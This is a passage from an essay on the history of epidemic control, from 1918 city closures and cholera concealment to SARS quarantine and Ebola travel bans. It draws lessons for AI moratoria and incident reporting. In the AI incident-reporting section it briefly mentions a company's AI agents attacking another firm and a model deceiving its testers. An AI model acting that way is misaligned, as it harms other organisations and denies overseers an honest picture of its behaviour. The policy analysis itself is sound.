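| Denver | 9 | 151 | 631 |

Cities that acted sooner reached their peak later. This was the strongest result, with a rank correlation of −0.74 between response time and the delay to the peak (on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no relationship). The correlations with total deaths were weaker. Slower cities tended to lose more people (0.37), and cities with longer restrictions tended to lose fewer (−0.39). Most cities combined school closures with bans on gatherings, typically for about four weeks.

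Correlations of this size leave much of the difference between cities unexplained. Pittsburgh acted a day sooner than Philadelphia by this measure and still did worse, perhaps partly because coal smoke had damaged people's lungs. The disease also reached many western cities later, after their officials had seen what happened in the east. The economist Robert Barro reanalysed data from the cities in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic* (2020). He agreed that restrictions had lowered the peak death rate relative to the average, but found only a small and statistically insignificant effect on total deaths. He suggested that closures of about a month may have been too short to do more than postpone infections.

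The timing of second peaks supports that explanation. Markel's team found no city that had a second peak while its first set of restrictions was in force, but several had one after reopening. St Louis lifted its restrictions in mid-November, saw deaths rise again and brought back many of the closures. Denver reopened on 11 November, as crowds celebrated the end of the war. When cases rose, officials ordered theatres and other places of amusement to close again, but the owners protested and the city switched to a mask order within a day.

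San Francisco had similar trouble with masks. Most people wore them when the city first required them in the autumn of 1918, and they celebrated when the rule ended on 21 November. When the city brought the rule back in January, after cases had risen again, many people resisted. Opponents formed an Anti-Mask League and held a large public meeting, and the city dropped the rule on 1 February.

### Did the closures hurt the economy?

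In March 2020 three economists, Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, examined whether these restrictions had reduced employment. In *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, they combined Markel's measures with census figures on manufacturing. They checked whether employment had changed differently between the years before and after the pandemic in cities with earlier or longer restrictions. In their first version, a city that acted ten days sooner had about 5% more manufacturing employment afterwards, and one that kept restrictions for 50 more days had about 6.5% more. They argued that the disease itself did the economic damage, so controlling it helped businesses too.

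Andrew Lilley, Matthew Lilley and Gianluca Rinaldi challenged this two months later in *Public Health Interventions and Economic Growth*. Many of the cities with strict measures were in the west, where populations had been growing quickly for years. Los Angeles would probably have added more factory jobs than Philadelphia between 1914 and 1919 even without an epidemic. Once the critics accounted for growth before the pandemic, the estimated effect of restrictions was close to zero, but so uncertain that the data were compatible with either a substantial benefit or a substantial cost.

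Correia, Luck and Verner replied that the critics' population figures for 1917 were projections from earlier censuses, so they were a poor guide to what had happened just before the pandemic. They also maintained that there was still no evidence that restrictions had made the downturn worse. In the version they published in 2022, they relied less on the large positive estimates and added reports from a trade journal of the time, which described similar business disruption in strict and lenient cities. They concluded that restrictions had not deepened the downturn.

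That narrower conclusion is reasonable, but the critics were right that the data can rule out very little. The manufacturing censuses came years apart, and the First World War fell between those of 1914 and 1919. Factories mostly stayed open, and the figures omit theatres and saloons, which lost much more business. The study is good evidence that a few weeks of closures did not ruin a city's industry, but much weaker evidence that the closures helped.

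### Equal rules, outside pressure and a long halt

An American court might be more lenient toward an AI moratorium than Morrow was toward the quarantines. Judges now give governments wide latitude to regulate business but are much stricter about racial discrimination, so a company that objected to a limit on compute would have a weaker case than Wong Wai had. A government could still lose if it stopped two companies and spared a favoured rival with equally large data centres, or if its inspectors singled out engineers of Chinese origin. A limit that applied to every developer above the same threshold would be easier to defend. Morrow's deference on the medical question also suggests that regulators might not have to prove that a catastrophe was coming, only that there was a serious reason to fear one and that the rule addressed it.

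The threat to California worked because the state depended on trade with other states, and because those states' scientists had evidence that California's governor could not suppress. A country that hosts data centres but imports all its chips would be vulnerable to similar pressure. The United States and China would be much harder to cut off, and each would suffer if it tried to cut off the other. To get evidence comparable to the cultures and autopsy records of 1903, outsiders would need access to training logs, computers or employees willing to talk. Even with good evidence, the other states took nearly three years to force a change, which is longer than a hidden AI project might need.

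The findings on cost apply least well to AI. A city that closed its theatres for a month in 1918 could reopen the same buildings to the same customers. If AI development stopped for five years, chips would become obsolete, investors would move their money and patients would wait longer for any drugs that AI might have found. Covid-19 restrictions lasted longer and are a somewhat closer comparison, but they did not halt a whole line of technology either, so estimates of a pause's cost depend heavily on assumptions about the growth it would prevent. Influenza was also keeping customers at home before any official closed a theatre, whereas people would blame nearly all the losses that followed an AI pause on the pause itself if it began before a disaster.

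Lifting an AI moratorium would also be riskier than reopening a city. An influenza wave eventually runs out of people to infect, so a city that stays closed long enough can reopen fairly safely. The danger from AI would not decline by itself during a halt. If manufacturers kept making chips, developers could restart with far more compute than before, and capabilities might then jump. A moratorium would have to limit chip stockpiles as well as training, and researchers would have to use the time to make the next systems safer.

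## Concealed outbreaks and trade losses, 1951–2002

By the middle of the twentieth century, governments had signed so many sanitary agreements that few countries followed the same rules. In *International Sanitary Regulations* (1952), Stowman counted 13 agreements still in use, the oldest from 1903. Ten countries still applied the shipping rules of 1912. About 40 countries, many of them important for air traffic, had never joined any convention.

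The earlier treaties had bound only the states that ratified them. WHO, founded in 1948, could make law more quickly because its constitution binds every member to the regulations its assembly adopts, unless the member rejects them or enters a reservation before a deadline. The assembly adopted the International Sanitary Regulations unanimously in May 1951, and they took effect in October 1952. Of the 69 active members and associate members, 48 made no reservation. Another ten, from the Communist bloc, had announced that they were leaving WHO.

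### The rules of 1951 and 1969

Fidler (2005) points out in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security* that, although the procedure was new, the regulations kept the Dresden bargain, in which states reported outbreaks in exchange for limits on the restrictions they would face. The regulations covered six diseases: cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. In 1969 WHO renamed them the International Health Regulations and dropped typhus and relapsing fever. It removed smallpox in 1981, after vaccination had eradicated the disease. Only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained, the same three diseases that delegates had discussed in Paris in 1851, so a government that found Ebola or HIV had no duty to report it.

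Under the 1969 text, which South Africa printed in full in a 1974 act, a health ministry that learned of a first case had 24 hours to notify WHO by telegram or telex, and another 24 to define the infected area. During an epidemic it had to report the number of cases and deaths at least weekly. WHO passed these reports on to every other government. The area could lose its infected status when twice the incubation period had passed since the last case, which meant ten days for cholera and twelve for plague.

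Other governments could then apply only the measures in the text, which were "the maximum measures applicable to international traffic". If a ship or aircraft arrived with cholera aboard, officials could keep suspected carriers under surveillance or in isolation for up to five days. They could treat cargo only if it came from an infected area and they had reason to think it was contaminated. They could no longer demand a bill of health. States could still impose extra measures on pilgrims and others travelling to mass gatherings.

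WHO had almost no means of enforcing any of this. It could investigate an outbreak only if the government consented. It could circulate information from its own surveillance "when appropriate", but it could not make a government answer questions. States could take a dispute to WHO's director-general and eventually to the International Court of Justice. The text set no penalty for a state that hid an outbreak or exceeded the maximum measures.

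### How both sides broke the bargain

In August 1970 doctors diagnosed the current pandemic strain of cholera in Guinea, the first diagnosis south of the Sahara. The authorities were reluctant to accept it, and newspaper reports drew accusations of an imperialist plot. International help therefore came late. By November the disease had spread through several neighbouring countries and reached Nigeria.

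South Korea had cholera at about the same time and was more open about it, but its officials still worried about how the news would look abroad. WHO's *70 years working together for health* describes a press conference in the port of Gunsan that WHO adviser Michael Anthal attended. When photographers rushed forward, a Korean official held documents in front of Anthal's face so that no picture would suggest WHO had confirmed the outbreak.

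Governments could also avoid the duty to report a disease by calling it something else. Ethiopia continued to do this long after 2002. Woodall's *Disease control by decree* describes an epidemic there with 60,000 cases, which the health ministry would only call "acute watery diarrhoea" because cholera was reportable.

WHO's surveillance system was "moribund" by the 1970s, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a Harvard research group. WHO made the problem worse by automatically publishing any case of a listed disease in its weekly bulletin, so a health ministry with a suspicious cluster of deaths could not use the formal system to ask for advice in private.

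Importing countries also broke their side of the agreement. Gostin, in *International Infectious Disease Law* (2004), found that some states banned travellers or goods without enough scientific justification, and some demanded health certificates for diseases not on the list, such as HIV. The two kinds of breach encouraged each other, because governments that expected an embargo had a reason to conceal outbreaks, and governments that distrusted their neighbours' reports had a reason to impose restrictions on suspicion. Under the earlier conventions, according to Stowman's account, the United States had reserved the right to decide for itself which places were infected because it did not trust other countries to report smallpox.

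### Cholera in Peru, 1991

On 29 January 1991 Peru's health ministry heard of an increase in stomach illness in Chancay, on the coast north of Lima. It sent a team, which identified cholera. By 9 February hospitals had admitted 1,859 patients and 66 people had died. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) used Peru and India to show what could happen to countries that reported outbreaks.

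Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador banned perishable food from Peru. Argentina banned Peruvian fish and suspended a football match. Within two weeks after the outbreak began, the European Community had stopped buying Peruvian fish, one of the country's main exports. According to Cash and Narasimhan, it then banned all Peruvian imports. The United States required tests on all Peruvian food. Some European countries sent Peruvian travellers home on arrival.

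WHO said that no government should restrict travel because of cholera, and that nobody had documented an outbreak caused by commercially imported food. Cooking and drying usually kill the bacterium. Despite the embargoes, cholera spread along the Pacific coast and inland to Brazil. By September 1994, the region had had more than a million cases and 9,642 deaths.

### Plague in Surat, 1994

On 20 September 1994 the civil hospital in Surat, an industrial city in western India, admitted seven patients who seemed to have pneumonia. Two died within a day. Their sputum contained rod-shaped bacteria that looked like plague under the microscope. Officials decided to announce plague without waiting a week for laboratory confirmation.

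As many as 500,000 people fled Surat and the surrounding area, and television stations abroad showed crowds in cloth masks. Doctors used a broad definition of a case to avoid missing anyone, which drove up the count across western India. The official total reached 876 cases and 52 deaths. A WHO team found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat and no cases in the major cities. An Indian public health institute later reported that no case met WHO's bacteriological standard.

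India notified WHO, examined departing passengers who had symptoms, and fumigated cargo. WHO asked other countries not to restrict trade or travel. Bangladesh nevertheless closed its border crossings to people and goods before anyone had confirmed a case. Bangladesh, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates stopped importing Indian food. Italy embargoed all Indian goods at its ports, and Sweden cancelled textile shipments. Airlines across Asia and the Middle East stopped flying to India.

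Cash and Narasimhan point out that Peru and Vietnam had more confirmed plague cases than India in 1993 and 1994 and faced no restrictions. The comparison is a little unfair, because doctors in Surat suspected pneumonic plague, which passes from person to person through the air. The 1969 rules allowed stronger measures against this form of plague, including six days' isolation for everyone on an aircraft that arrived with a case. But they gave no grounds for an embargo on textiles from a country whose ports had no plague.

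### Where the loss figures came from

Cash and Narasimhan put India's losses at more than $2 billion and Peru's lost trade in 1991 at more than $770 million. Other writers have often cited their paper, but Cash and Narasimhan did not calculate either figure. The figure for India seems to come from a 1997 law article by Fidler and colleagues, and the one for Peru from a 1998 article by two WHO officials, David Heymann and Guénaël Rodier. The sources are hard to trace because many of the reference numbers in the paper's text are one higher than those in its reference list.

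The paper also describes the Peruvian figure inconsistently. According to the English text, Peru lost $770 million "on trade alone" and another $150 million in tourism. According to the French and Spanish summaries, it lost more than $700 million in trade and tourism together. The tourism estimate appears to come from a newspaper article from April 1991, less than three months into the epidemic. For Chile, the text gives a predicted loss of more than $300 million, but the headline of the article it appears to rely on gives $500 million.

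The least plausible number is India's reported loss of "at least 2.2 million tourists" in a season, since India received only about 1.9 million foreign visitors in all of 1994. The number apparently comes from a newspaper article published on 9 October, less than three weeks after the first patients entered hospital, when the tourist season had barely begun. Cash and Narasimhan also mention that India's trade deficit more than doubled that year, but most of the year had passed before the outbreak, and a deficit can grow because imports rise.

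WHO's *Global Crises* (2002) gives a lower estimate for India of $1.7 billion. None of these estimates separates the effect of the embargoes from that of the disease or public fear, so they can't show how much the two countries would have saved if everyone had followed the rules. They do suggest that the losses were large. A health minister deciding whether to report the next outbreak would probably have heard the $2 billion figure without the doubts about it.

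### When reporting pays

A simple model of that minister's decision has four quantities. Let L be the trade loss when other countries learn of the outbreak, and B the value of the help a country gets by reporting it. Let d be the probability that others find out if the country hides the outbreak, and P the extra penalty for having hidden it.

A country that reports loses L but gains B, so its net cost is L − B. A country that hides the outbreak pays nothing if it succeeds and L + P if it fails, so its expected cost is d(L + P). Reporting therefore pays when

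L − B < d(L + P), or equivalently d > (L − B) / (L + P).

If L is $2 billion, roughly the estimate for India, and B and P have illustrative values of $0.2 billion and $0.5 billion, reporting costs $1.8 billion and a discovered lie costs $2.5 billion. The government should report only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 1.8 / 2.5, or 72%. At 50%, hiding has an expected cost of $1.25 billion, which is much cheaper than reporting. At 80%, the expected cost of hiding rises to $2 billion, and reporting is the better choice. With WHO's lower estimate of India's losses, the threshold would be 68%, so the dispute over that figure makes little difference here.

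The table shows what happens when one of the other quantities changes by $0.5 billion.

| Change from the starting values | Chance of discovery above which reporting pays |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| More help for countries that report (B = 0.7) | 52% |
| A larger penalty for hiding (P = 1.0) | 60% |
| Smaller trade losses for every country with a known outbreak (L = 1.5) | 65% |
| Smaller trade losses only for countries that report | 52% |
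| No penalty for hiding (P = 0) | 90% |

Limiting trade restrictions for everyone helps less than one might expect, because it also reduces the trade a country loses if it is caught hiding an outbreak. The limit works much better if countries that hide outbreaks lose its protection. The 1969 rules capped restrictions for all countries, although importers ignored the cap, and set no penalty for concealment, as in the last row of the table.

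Ethiopia's later experience shows how a country can lose B. The Taipei Times (2017) reported that Ethiopian officials were again calling an outbreak acute watery diarrhoea rather than cholera, and that aid workers could not release a new cholera vaccine for the affected regions without confirmation that it was cholera. The government had failed to keep the disease secret during an earlier denial, because someone smuggled stool samples out of the country and laboratories found cholera in them.

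The model leaves out time. A hidden epidemic can grow until its discovery costs far more than an early report would have, but it can also die out, or come to light only after the minister has left office. The model also treats a government as one person with full information. A local official may hide deaths from the capital, and a poor country may have no laboratory able to identify the disease. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* mentions reports that wait for clearance at several levels of government. Observers abroad may mistake such delays for concealment, but a larger penalty would do little to shorten them.

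Part of L is beyond any government's control, because tourists and importers can stay away without an official ban. According to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, even countries without cases can lose business when a neighbour has an outbreak. The formula counts only the reporting country's costs and benefits, so it leaves out the thousands of lives an early warning may save elsewhere, unless other countries pay for the warning through B.

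### E-mail lists and news scanning

In the 1990s governments began to lose control over d. ProMED-mail, an e-mail list on which doctors and scientists share reports of outbreaks, started in August 1994, a month before the plague scare in Surat. Anyone with e-mail could send in a report, and expert moderators checked it before passing it on. A doctor no longer needed the health ministry's permission to alert colleagues abroad.

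Canadian health officials and WHO followed in 1997 with the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, software that continuously searches online news for signs of an outbreak. Cash and Narasimhan reported that by the end of the decade, hundreds of postings about outbreaks appeared around the world each day, and WHO compared them with information from laboratories, its country offices, other UN agencies and military networks. WHO's public website listed only outbreaks it had confirmed.

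These sources gave WHO something specific to ask a government about, but the regulations did not oblige the government to answer. *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*, from the American Society of International Law, lists WHO's inability to use information from non-governmental sources among the weaknesses of the old rules.

The chance of discovery also rose unevenly. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* found that outbreaks were reported sooner where people had internet access and a free press. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* found that the gap between the dates of ProMED-mail's and WHO's reports was associated with a country's civil liberties. The study could not account for differences in communications, so it may exaggerate the effect of openness. Still, a government that censored its newspapers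 could probably expect a lower *d* than India could.

Faster news also harmed honest countries, because a false rumour could now start an embargo before anyone had tested a sample. In 2002 WHO proposed using this threat to give governments a reason to report. A government could notify WHO provisionally and in confidence, and the two would assess the danger together. WHO would also use unofficial reports, and governments would have to respond when it asked about them. A country that had not involved WHO would lack its support when the news came out. In the formula, the plan would raise B, d and P together.

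### Reporting dangerous AI incidents

Suppose a regulator shuts down any AI developer that reports a dangerous incident, offers it no help, and imposes no extra penalty on a developer that hides an incident and is later found out. B and P are then zero, so a developer gains by reporting only if L is less than dL, which is impossible because d is a probability and cannot exceed one. Even a developer certain to be found out would gain nothing by reporting first.

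A small fixed fine would barely change this. If a shutdown cost a company $20 billion, and B and P stayed at $0.2 billion and $0.5 billion, the company should report only if it thought the chance of discovery was at least about 97%. Penalties for concealment would have to grow with the cost of a shutdown, for example through a much longer suspension for a company that hid the incident.

Regulators could not safely rule out a long shutdown, but they could waive fines for the original error and offer technical help. Governments would also have to keep to any limits they promised on their response, which importing countries did not do in 1991 or 1994. A channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other would have the same weakness if either country could use a report to justify new trade restrictions.

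The chance of discovery would depend on the kind of incident. If a company's agents attack another firm, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, the victim can make it public. If a model deceives its testers inside the company, perhaps only a few employees will know, and they may own shares, which would give them a reason to keep quiet. Embedded evaluators and legal protection for whistleblowers would matter most in these cases, because the press is unlikely to notice them.

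A reporting rule based on a short list of named incidents would encourage companies to call incidents something else, as Ethiopia did with cholera. Under WHO's 2002 draft, reporting depended instead on how serious and unexpected an event was and whether it could spread. Such a rule requires judgement, so cautious companies would sometimes report false alarms, as India may largely have done. Keeping early reports confidential would reduce the harm from false alarms, but other developers might be running similar models in the meantime, so the confidentiality would need a short time limit.

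WHO's opt-out procedure would also suit AI, because the members of a treaty could update a compute threshold without waiting years for every parliament to ratify the change. But the procedure could not bind a state that stayed outside the treaty. In 1952 the absent Communist countries included China. Cholera was endemic in parts of the south, and Stowman noted that no recent information was available from the country.

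## From SARS to Ebola: the revised Regulations in use, 2003–2019

WHO was still consulting governments about its 2002 plan when a new disease showed why the old rules needed replacing. On 11 February 2003, China's health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths from an unexplained pneumonia in the southern province of Guangdong. The day before, someone had asked on ProMED-mail about rumoured deaths there. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, the ministry later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November 2002. The delay did not break WHO rules, because the 1969 regulations did not cover new diseases.

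In late February 2003, a doctor from Guangzhou who had severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong. A woman staying on the same floor then flew home to Singapore and went into hospital. Wilder-Smith and Goh, in *The 2003 SARS Outbreak In Singapore*, found that she infected 22 people before doctors isolated her, and traced 109 cases back to her. SARS eventually reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and killed about 800.

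Officials in Beijing kept hiding cases into April. Hospital staff told *Time* magazine that they had put patients in ambulances or moved them to a hotel while WHO experts visited. Jiang Yanyong, an army surgeon, wrote to journalists that the city had far more cases than the government admitted. On 20 April the government raised the official count for Beijing from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor.

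### Mass quarantine in 2003

Doctors had no vaccine or quick test for SARS, so governments isolated the sick and quarantined people who had been near them. In Toronto, quarantine was mostly voluntary. Cetron and Simone (2004), in *Battling 21st-Century Scourges with a 14th-Century Toolbox*, report that officials advised 30,000 people to stay at home, although *SARS Control and Psychological Effects of Quarantine, Toronto, Canada* puts the number at more than 15,000. Officials issued only 27 enforcement orders. They also supplied masks, thermometers, food and money.

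Few of the people in quarantine turned out to have SARS. The figures below for Singapore come from Wilder-Smith and Goh, and those for Taiwan come from CDC's *Use of Quarantine to Prevent Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*. The Beijing figures come from Cetron and Simone and from Bell's *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003* (2004).

| Place and group | People held or monitored | Share later diagnosed with SARS |
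|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, close contacts of patients | 50,319 | 0.22% |
| Taiwan, travellers from affected areas | 80,813 | 0.03% |
| Singapore, home quarantine or telephone checks | 12,194 | 0.48% |
| Beijing, mostly close contacts | 30,178 | 3.8–6.3% |

The shares differ partly because each government defined a contact differently. Taiwan included anyone who had sat within three rows of a patient on an aircraft. CDC's *Efficiency of Quarantine During an Epidemic of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, a survey of 1,010 quarantined people in Beijing, found a lower rate of 2.3%. It also found that the city could have quarantined about 66% fewer people by including only those who had been in contact with a patient who was already ill.

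Enforcement was strictest in Singapore and Taiwan. *Singapore Uses Webcams to Enforce SARS Quarantine* (2003) reports that by 10 April, nine of the 490 people under orders in Singapore had broken quarantine, despite a fine of more than $5,000. The government put cameras in homes and threatened to use electronic wristbands. In Taiwan, health workers or civil servants visited or telephoned quarantined people every day, and police guarded the rooms in government quarantine centres. Offenders faced fines of up to $8,824 and up to two years in prison. Officials at first planned video monitoring for people who broke the rules, but so few did that officials extended it to almost everyone under home quarantine in the two largest cities.

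Taiwan fined 286 people, or 0.2% of those it quarantined. It also delivered meals to close contacts, arranged care for relatives, and paid each person the equivalent of $147 when their quarantine ended. These figures don't include breaches that nobody noticed, and some of the most harmful breaches were unintentional. In Toronto, health workers who mistook early symptoms for tiredness went to work and infected patients and colleagues.

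The epidemic was over by July 2003, even though quarantine also missed most of the people who fell ill. According to *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan*, only 24 of the island's 480 confirmed patients had been in quarantine beforehand. In Singapore the figure was 58 of the 206 probable cases that officials counted during the outbreak. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003* found that 42.9% of probable patients there had neither met a known patient nor travelled to an affected area. Border checks did even worse, with fever scans detecting no cases among the more than 35 million arriving travellers Bell counted. More than half of the infected travellers in one international survey felt well until after they had arrived.

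### Why a leaky quarantine can work

Suppose each person with a disease infects three others on average. If controls prevent 60% of those infections, each case still leads to 1.2 more, and 100 cases lead to about 620 new ones in the tenth round of infection. If controls prevent 80%, each case leads to only 0.6 more, so 100 cases lead to 60, then 36, and the outbreak dies out after about 150 further infections. The outbreak shrinks if controls prevent more than two thirds of infections, because each case then leads to fewer than one more on average. Officials therefore do not need to find everyone. They can combine several imperfect measures, as they did in 2003 with infection control in hospitals, quick isolation and quarantine.

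Reaching that line is harder when people infect others before they have symptoms. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) uses R₀ for the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune and there are no controls, and θ for the share of infections that come from people who don't yet have symptoms or never develop them. If doctors isolate every patient as soon as symptoms appear, only those infections remain, and each case leads to R₀θ others. The outbreak ends if R₀θ is below one, that is, if θ is less than 1/R₀.

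| Disease | R₀ | Estimated θ | Largest θ at which isolation alone could work (1/R₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | Under 11% | 25–50% |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 10–25% |
| HIV | 1–5 | Over 80% | 20–100% |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30–50% | 5% or more |

SARS was unusually easy to stop because patients were most infectious in their second week of illness, when many were already in hospital. Fraser and colleagues found that for smallpox, doctors would need to trace and quarantine contacts as well as isolate patients. Influenza would probably keep spreading even if isolation and tracing were 90% effective, because people pass it on so early. The upper limit for influenza's R₀ comes from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school, where infection spreads unusually easily.

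Isolation is never perfect. If doctors isolate a share ε of patients, each case leads to R₀(1 − ε + εθ) others. With an R₀ of 3 and θ at 11%, the highest value Fraser and colleagues thought plausible for SARS, ε has to be about 75% for the outbreak to shrink. Delays make this harder, since a patient who waits two days before going to hospital can infect people in the meantime. The model also assumes that everyone mixes equally, but a few patients caused a large share of SARS infections, so missing one of them could matter much more than missing an average patient.

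### When one evader is enough

A ban on building a dangerous AI system has no such dividing line if one finished project could cause the catastrophe. Stopping 95% of infections would have ended SARS within weeks. But if ten groups run covert AI projects, and each independently has a 5% chance of finishing before anyone stops it, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one succeeds. To keep that risk down to 5%, inspectors would have to cut each project's chance of success to about 0.5%.

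The projects might not be independent. If they all relied on the same gap in the inspectors' methods, they would tend to succeed or fail together. That would make it less likely that any succeeded, but more likely that several succeeded at once. Good detection would also reduce the number of projects by discouraging some groups from trying.

Some quarantines can fail because of a single missed case. One traveller started most of the SARS outbreak in Singapore, although one more missed patient makes little difference once a country has the disease. American Samoa's quarantine in 1918 would also have failed if one boat carrying influenza had landed.

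A pause meant only to gain time can work despite some evasion, provided the evaders are small and slow. Bell made a similar point about influenza, which public health measures could not stop but might delay while manufacturers produced a vaccine. A group with 100 hidden H100 chips would need about 15 months at peak speed to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues attribute to DeepSeek-R1. A training run 100 times as large would take it 127 years. If dangerous systems require runs of that size, inspectors could miss many small groups without defeating the purpose of the pause.

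This argument gets weaker the longer the pause lasts. If better methods cut the operations needed by two thirds every year, after four years the 127-year run would take about a year and a half. A pause on research would slow such improvements, but chip smuggling could give the evaders more hardware, and a stolen model would give them a head start. A pause of two or three years could therefore work despite leaks that would ruin one lasting decades.

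### An outbreak under the 2005 rules

WHO's members adopted the revised International Health Regulations in May 2005, and the Regulations took effect in June 2007. They cover any event that might become an international emergency, whatever its cause. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa shows how the procedure works.

The revised Regulations give a government 48 hours to assess an urgent report. Its officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The first known patient in Guinea's Ebola outbreak, a two-year-old boy in the village of Meliandou, fell ill on 28 December 2013. The outbreak would have met the test easily, but doctors there had never seen the disease and took nearly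 three months to identify it. The government reported it in March 2014. Because the 24 hours begin only after officials have assessed an event, a country that detects an outbreak late has not necessarily broken the rule.

WHO may now also act on unofficial reports. It can ask a government to verify a rumour, and the government must send at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate, WHO may share what it knows with other countries. It did so in September 2019, after hearing unofficially that a woman in Tanzania had died of suspected Ebola. Tanzania said it had no Ebola but would not provide the details WHO requested, and WHO announced that it had asked for them several times without success.

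WHO could not send inspectors to Tanzania to investigate because visits in global health require the state's explicit consent, as Burci, Chabert and colleagues (2023) explain in *Implementation and Compliance in International Law*. By contrast, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request an inspection of another member without its consent. Hannon, Schwalbe and Lehtimaki (2024) blame governments for WHO's lack of a similar power. During later treaty talks, the United States and other rich countries made clear that they would not accept mandatory investigations either.

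If an outbreak is serious enough, WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern after consulting a committee of experts. The director-general declared one for Ebola on 8 August 2014, more than four months after the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had warned of an "unprecedented epidemic". WHO advised affected countries to screen departing travellers for fever, and advised other countries against general bans on travel or trade.

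Such advice is not binding. A government may impose stricter measures if they give at least as much protection as WHO's advice and restrict travellers no more than reasonable alternatives. If it turns travellers away or holds them for more than 24 hours, it must send WHO its scientific reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask it to reconsider and can publicise the measures, but the regulations set no penalty. In the formula for when reporting benefits a government, the revision raised *d*, the chance that others would discover a hidden outbreak, but *L*, the trade losses, still depended largely on other governments.

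### Faster discovery

Outbreaks were discovered faster after June 2007. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, studied 347 outbreaks from WHO's bulletins. Half were discovered within 20 days of the first symptoms, and half were made public within 32. On any given day, an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered after June 2007 than before. The paper calls this an 84% reduction in delay, but if the daily chance of discovery stays constant during an outbreak, the average delay fell by about 46%.

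The new rules may explain little of the improvement. When the researchers moved the dividing line to June of other years, the improvement was largest with the line at 2005, two years before the rules took effect. SARS had already frightened governments into improving their surveillance, and internet access was spreading. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* found that adoption of the 2005 rules was associated with a smaller gap between ProMED-mail's reports and WHO's, but it warned that a sharp drop in 2003 might have distorted its results.

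Governments did not clearly become quicker to tell the public. Kluberg and colleagues found only an 18% increase in the daily probability of an announcement after 2007, which could be due to chance. Governments may have been waiting for laboratories to confirm results, but some were probably also reluctant to announce outbreaks. A later study by the political scientist Catherine Worsnop, *Concealing Disease*, found that unwillingness as well as inability delayed reports between 1996 and 2014. Neither study's data include outbreaks that governments concealed completely, so both probably make reporting look better than it was.

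### Barriers against travellers and trade

Other countries were much less willing to limit their restrictions. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, 47 states imposed barriers against WHO's advice, including bans on pork from countries with cases. In *Provoking Barriers*, Worsnop (2017) counted 44 states that did so during the Ebola outbreak, by cancelling flights, restricting visas or demanding health certificates. WHO, which depended on these governments for money and cooperation, did not use its power to name any of them in either emergency. Many of the pork bans targeted the United States, which warned other countries to lift them but apparently punished none.

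Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, used a broader method and found more cases. They searched the official websites and travel advice of 187 countries in spring 2015 and found that 58 had exceeded or disregarded the recommendations. Of these, 43 refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in the affected countries. Australia and Canada were among them, although the Australian government denied that its policy was a travel ban. Eight others required a certificate that the traveller did not have Ebola. These certificates were weak evidence, because symptoms can take 21 days to appear and a test can miss the virus until the third day of illness. Iraq exempted travellers with diplomatic passports, although they were just as susceptible to infection.

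The restrictions made it harder to fight the epidemic at its source. *Ebola*, a review of the international response, reports that flights into Liberia fell from 27 a week to six, which delayed medical supplies and experts.

Worsnop argues that WHO's declaration itself provoked many of the barriers. Of the 44 states that imposed them, only Gambia and Bahrain did so before 8 August. The other 42 began on 9 August or later, and nearly half of the 44 acted within about two weeks of the declaration. In those two weeks, about 1.3 more countries a day imposed barriers than at other times, after allowing for the number of Ebola cases. The link remained when Worsnop allowed for media coverage.

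The timing suggests that states were reacting to WHO's declaration, but other events may also have led them to impose barriers. In late July an infected traveller had flown from Liberia to Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities, and started an outbreak there. Worsnop found that African states were especially likely to impose barriers in the two weeks after the declaration, which could reflect fear of a similar outbreak as easily as a reaction to WHO. A second wave of barriers followed in October, when a nurse caught Ebola in Texas.

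WHO's advisers worried about the same effect. In June 2019, during another Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the emergency committee advised against declaring an international emergency, and its acting chair said that there was little to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. The committee changed its mind in July, after a case in the border city of Goma. WHO has a reason to delay a declaration if it brings punishment on the country that needs help.

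### The cordon around West Point

Liberia's government used a much older method in its capital, Monrovia. West Point, a crowded slum on a peninsula there, had perhaps 75,000 residents in 2014. On 16 August, residents raided a school that officials had turned into a holding centre for suspected Ebola patients, because they were angry that it was taking people from other parts of the city. Patients fled, and looters carried off soiled mattresses.

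Before dawn on 20 August, soldiers and police closed off the whole district with barricades and barbed wire, while boats patrolled the shore. The residents had no time to stock up on food or arrange to miss work. When security forces escorted a local official and her family out, a crowd threw stones and tried to break through. Soldiers opened fire. A 15-year-old boy, Shakie Kamara, died of wounds to his legs.

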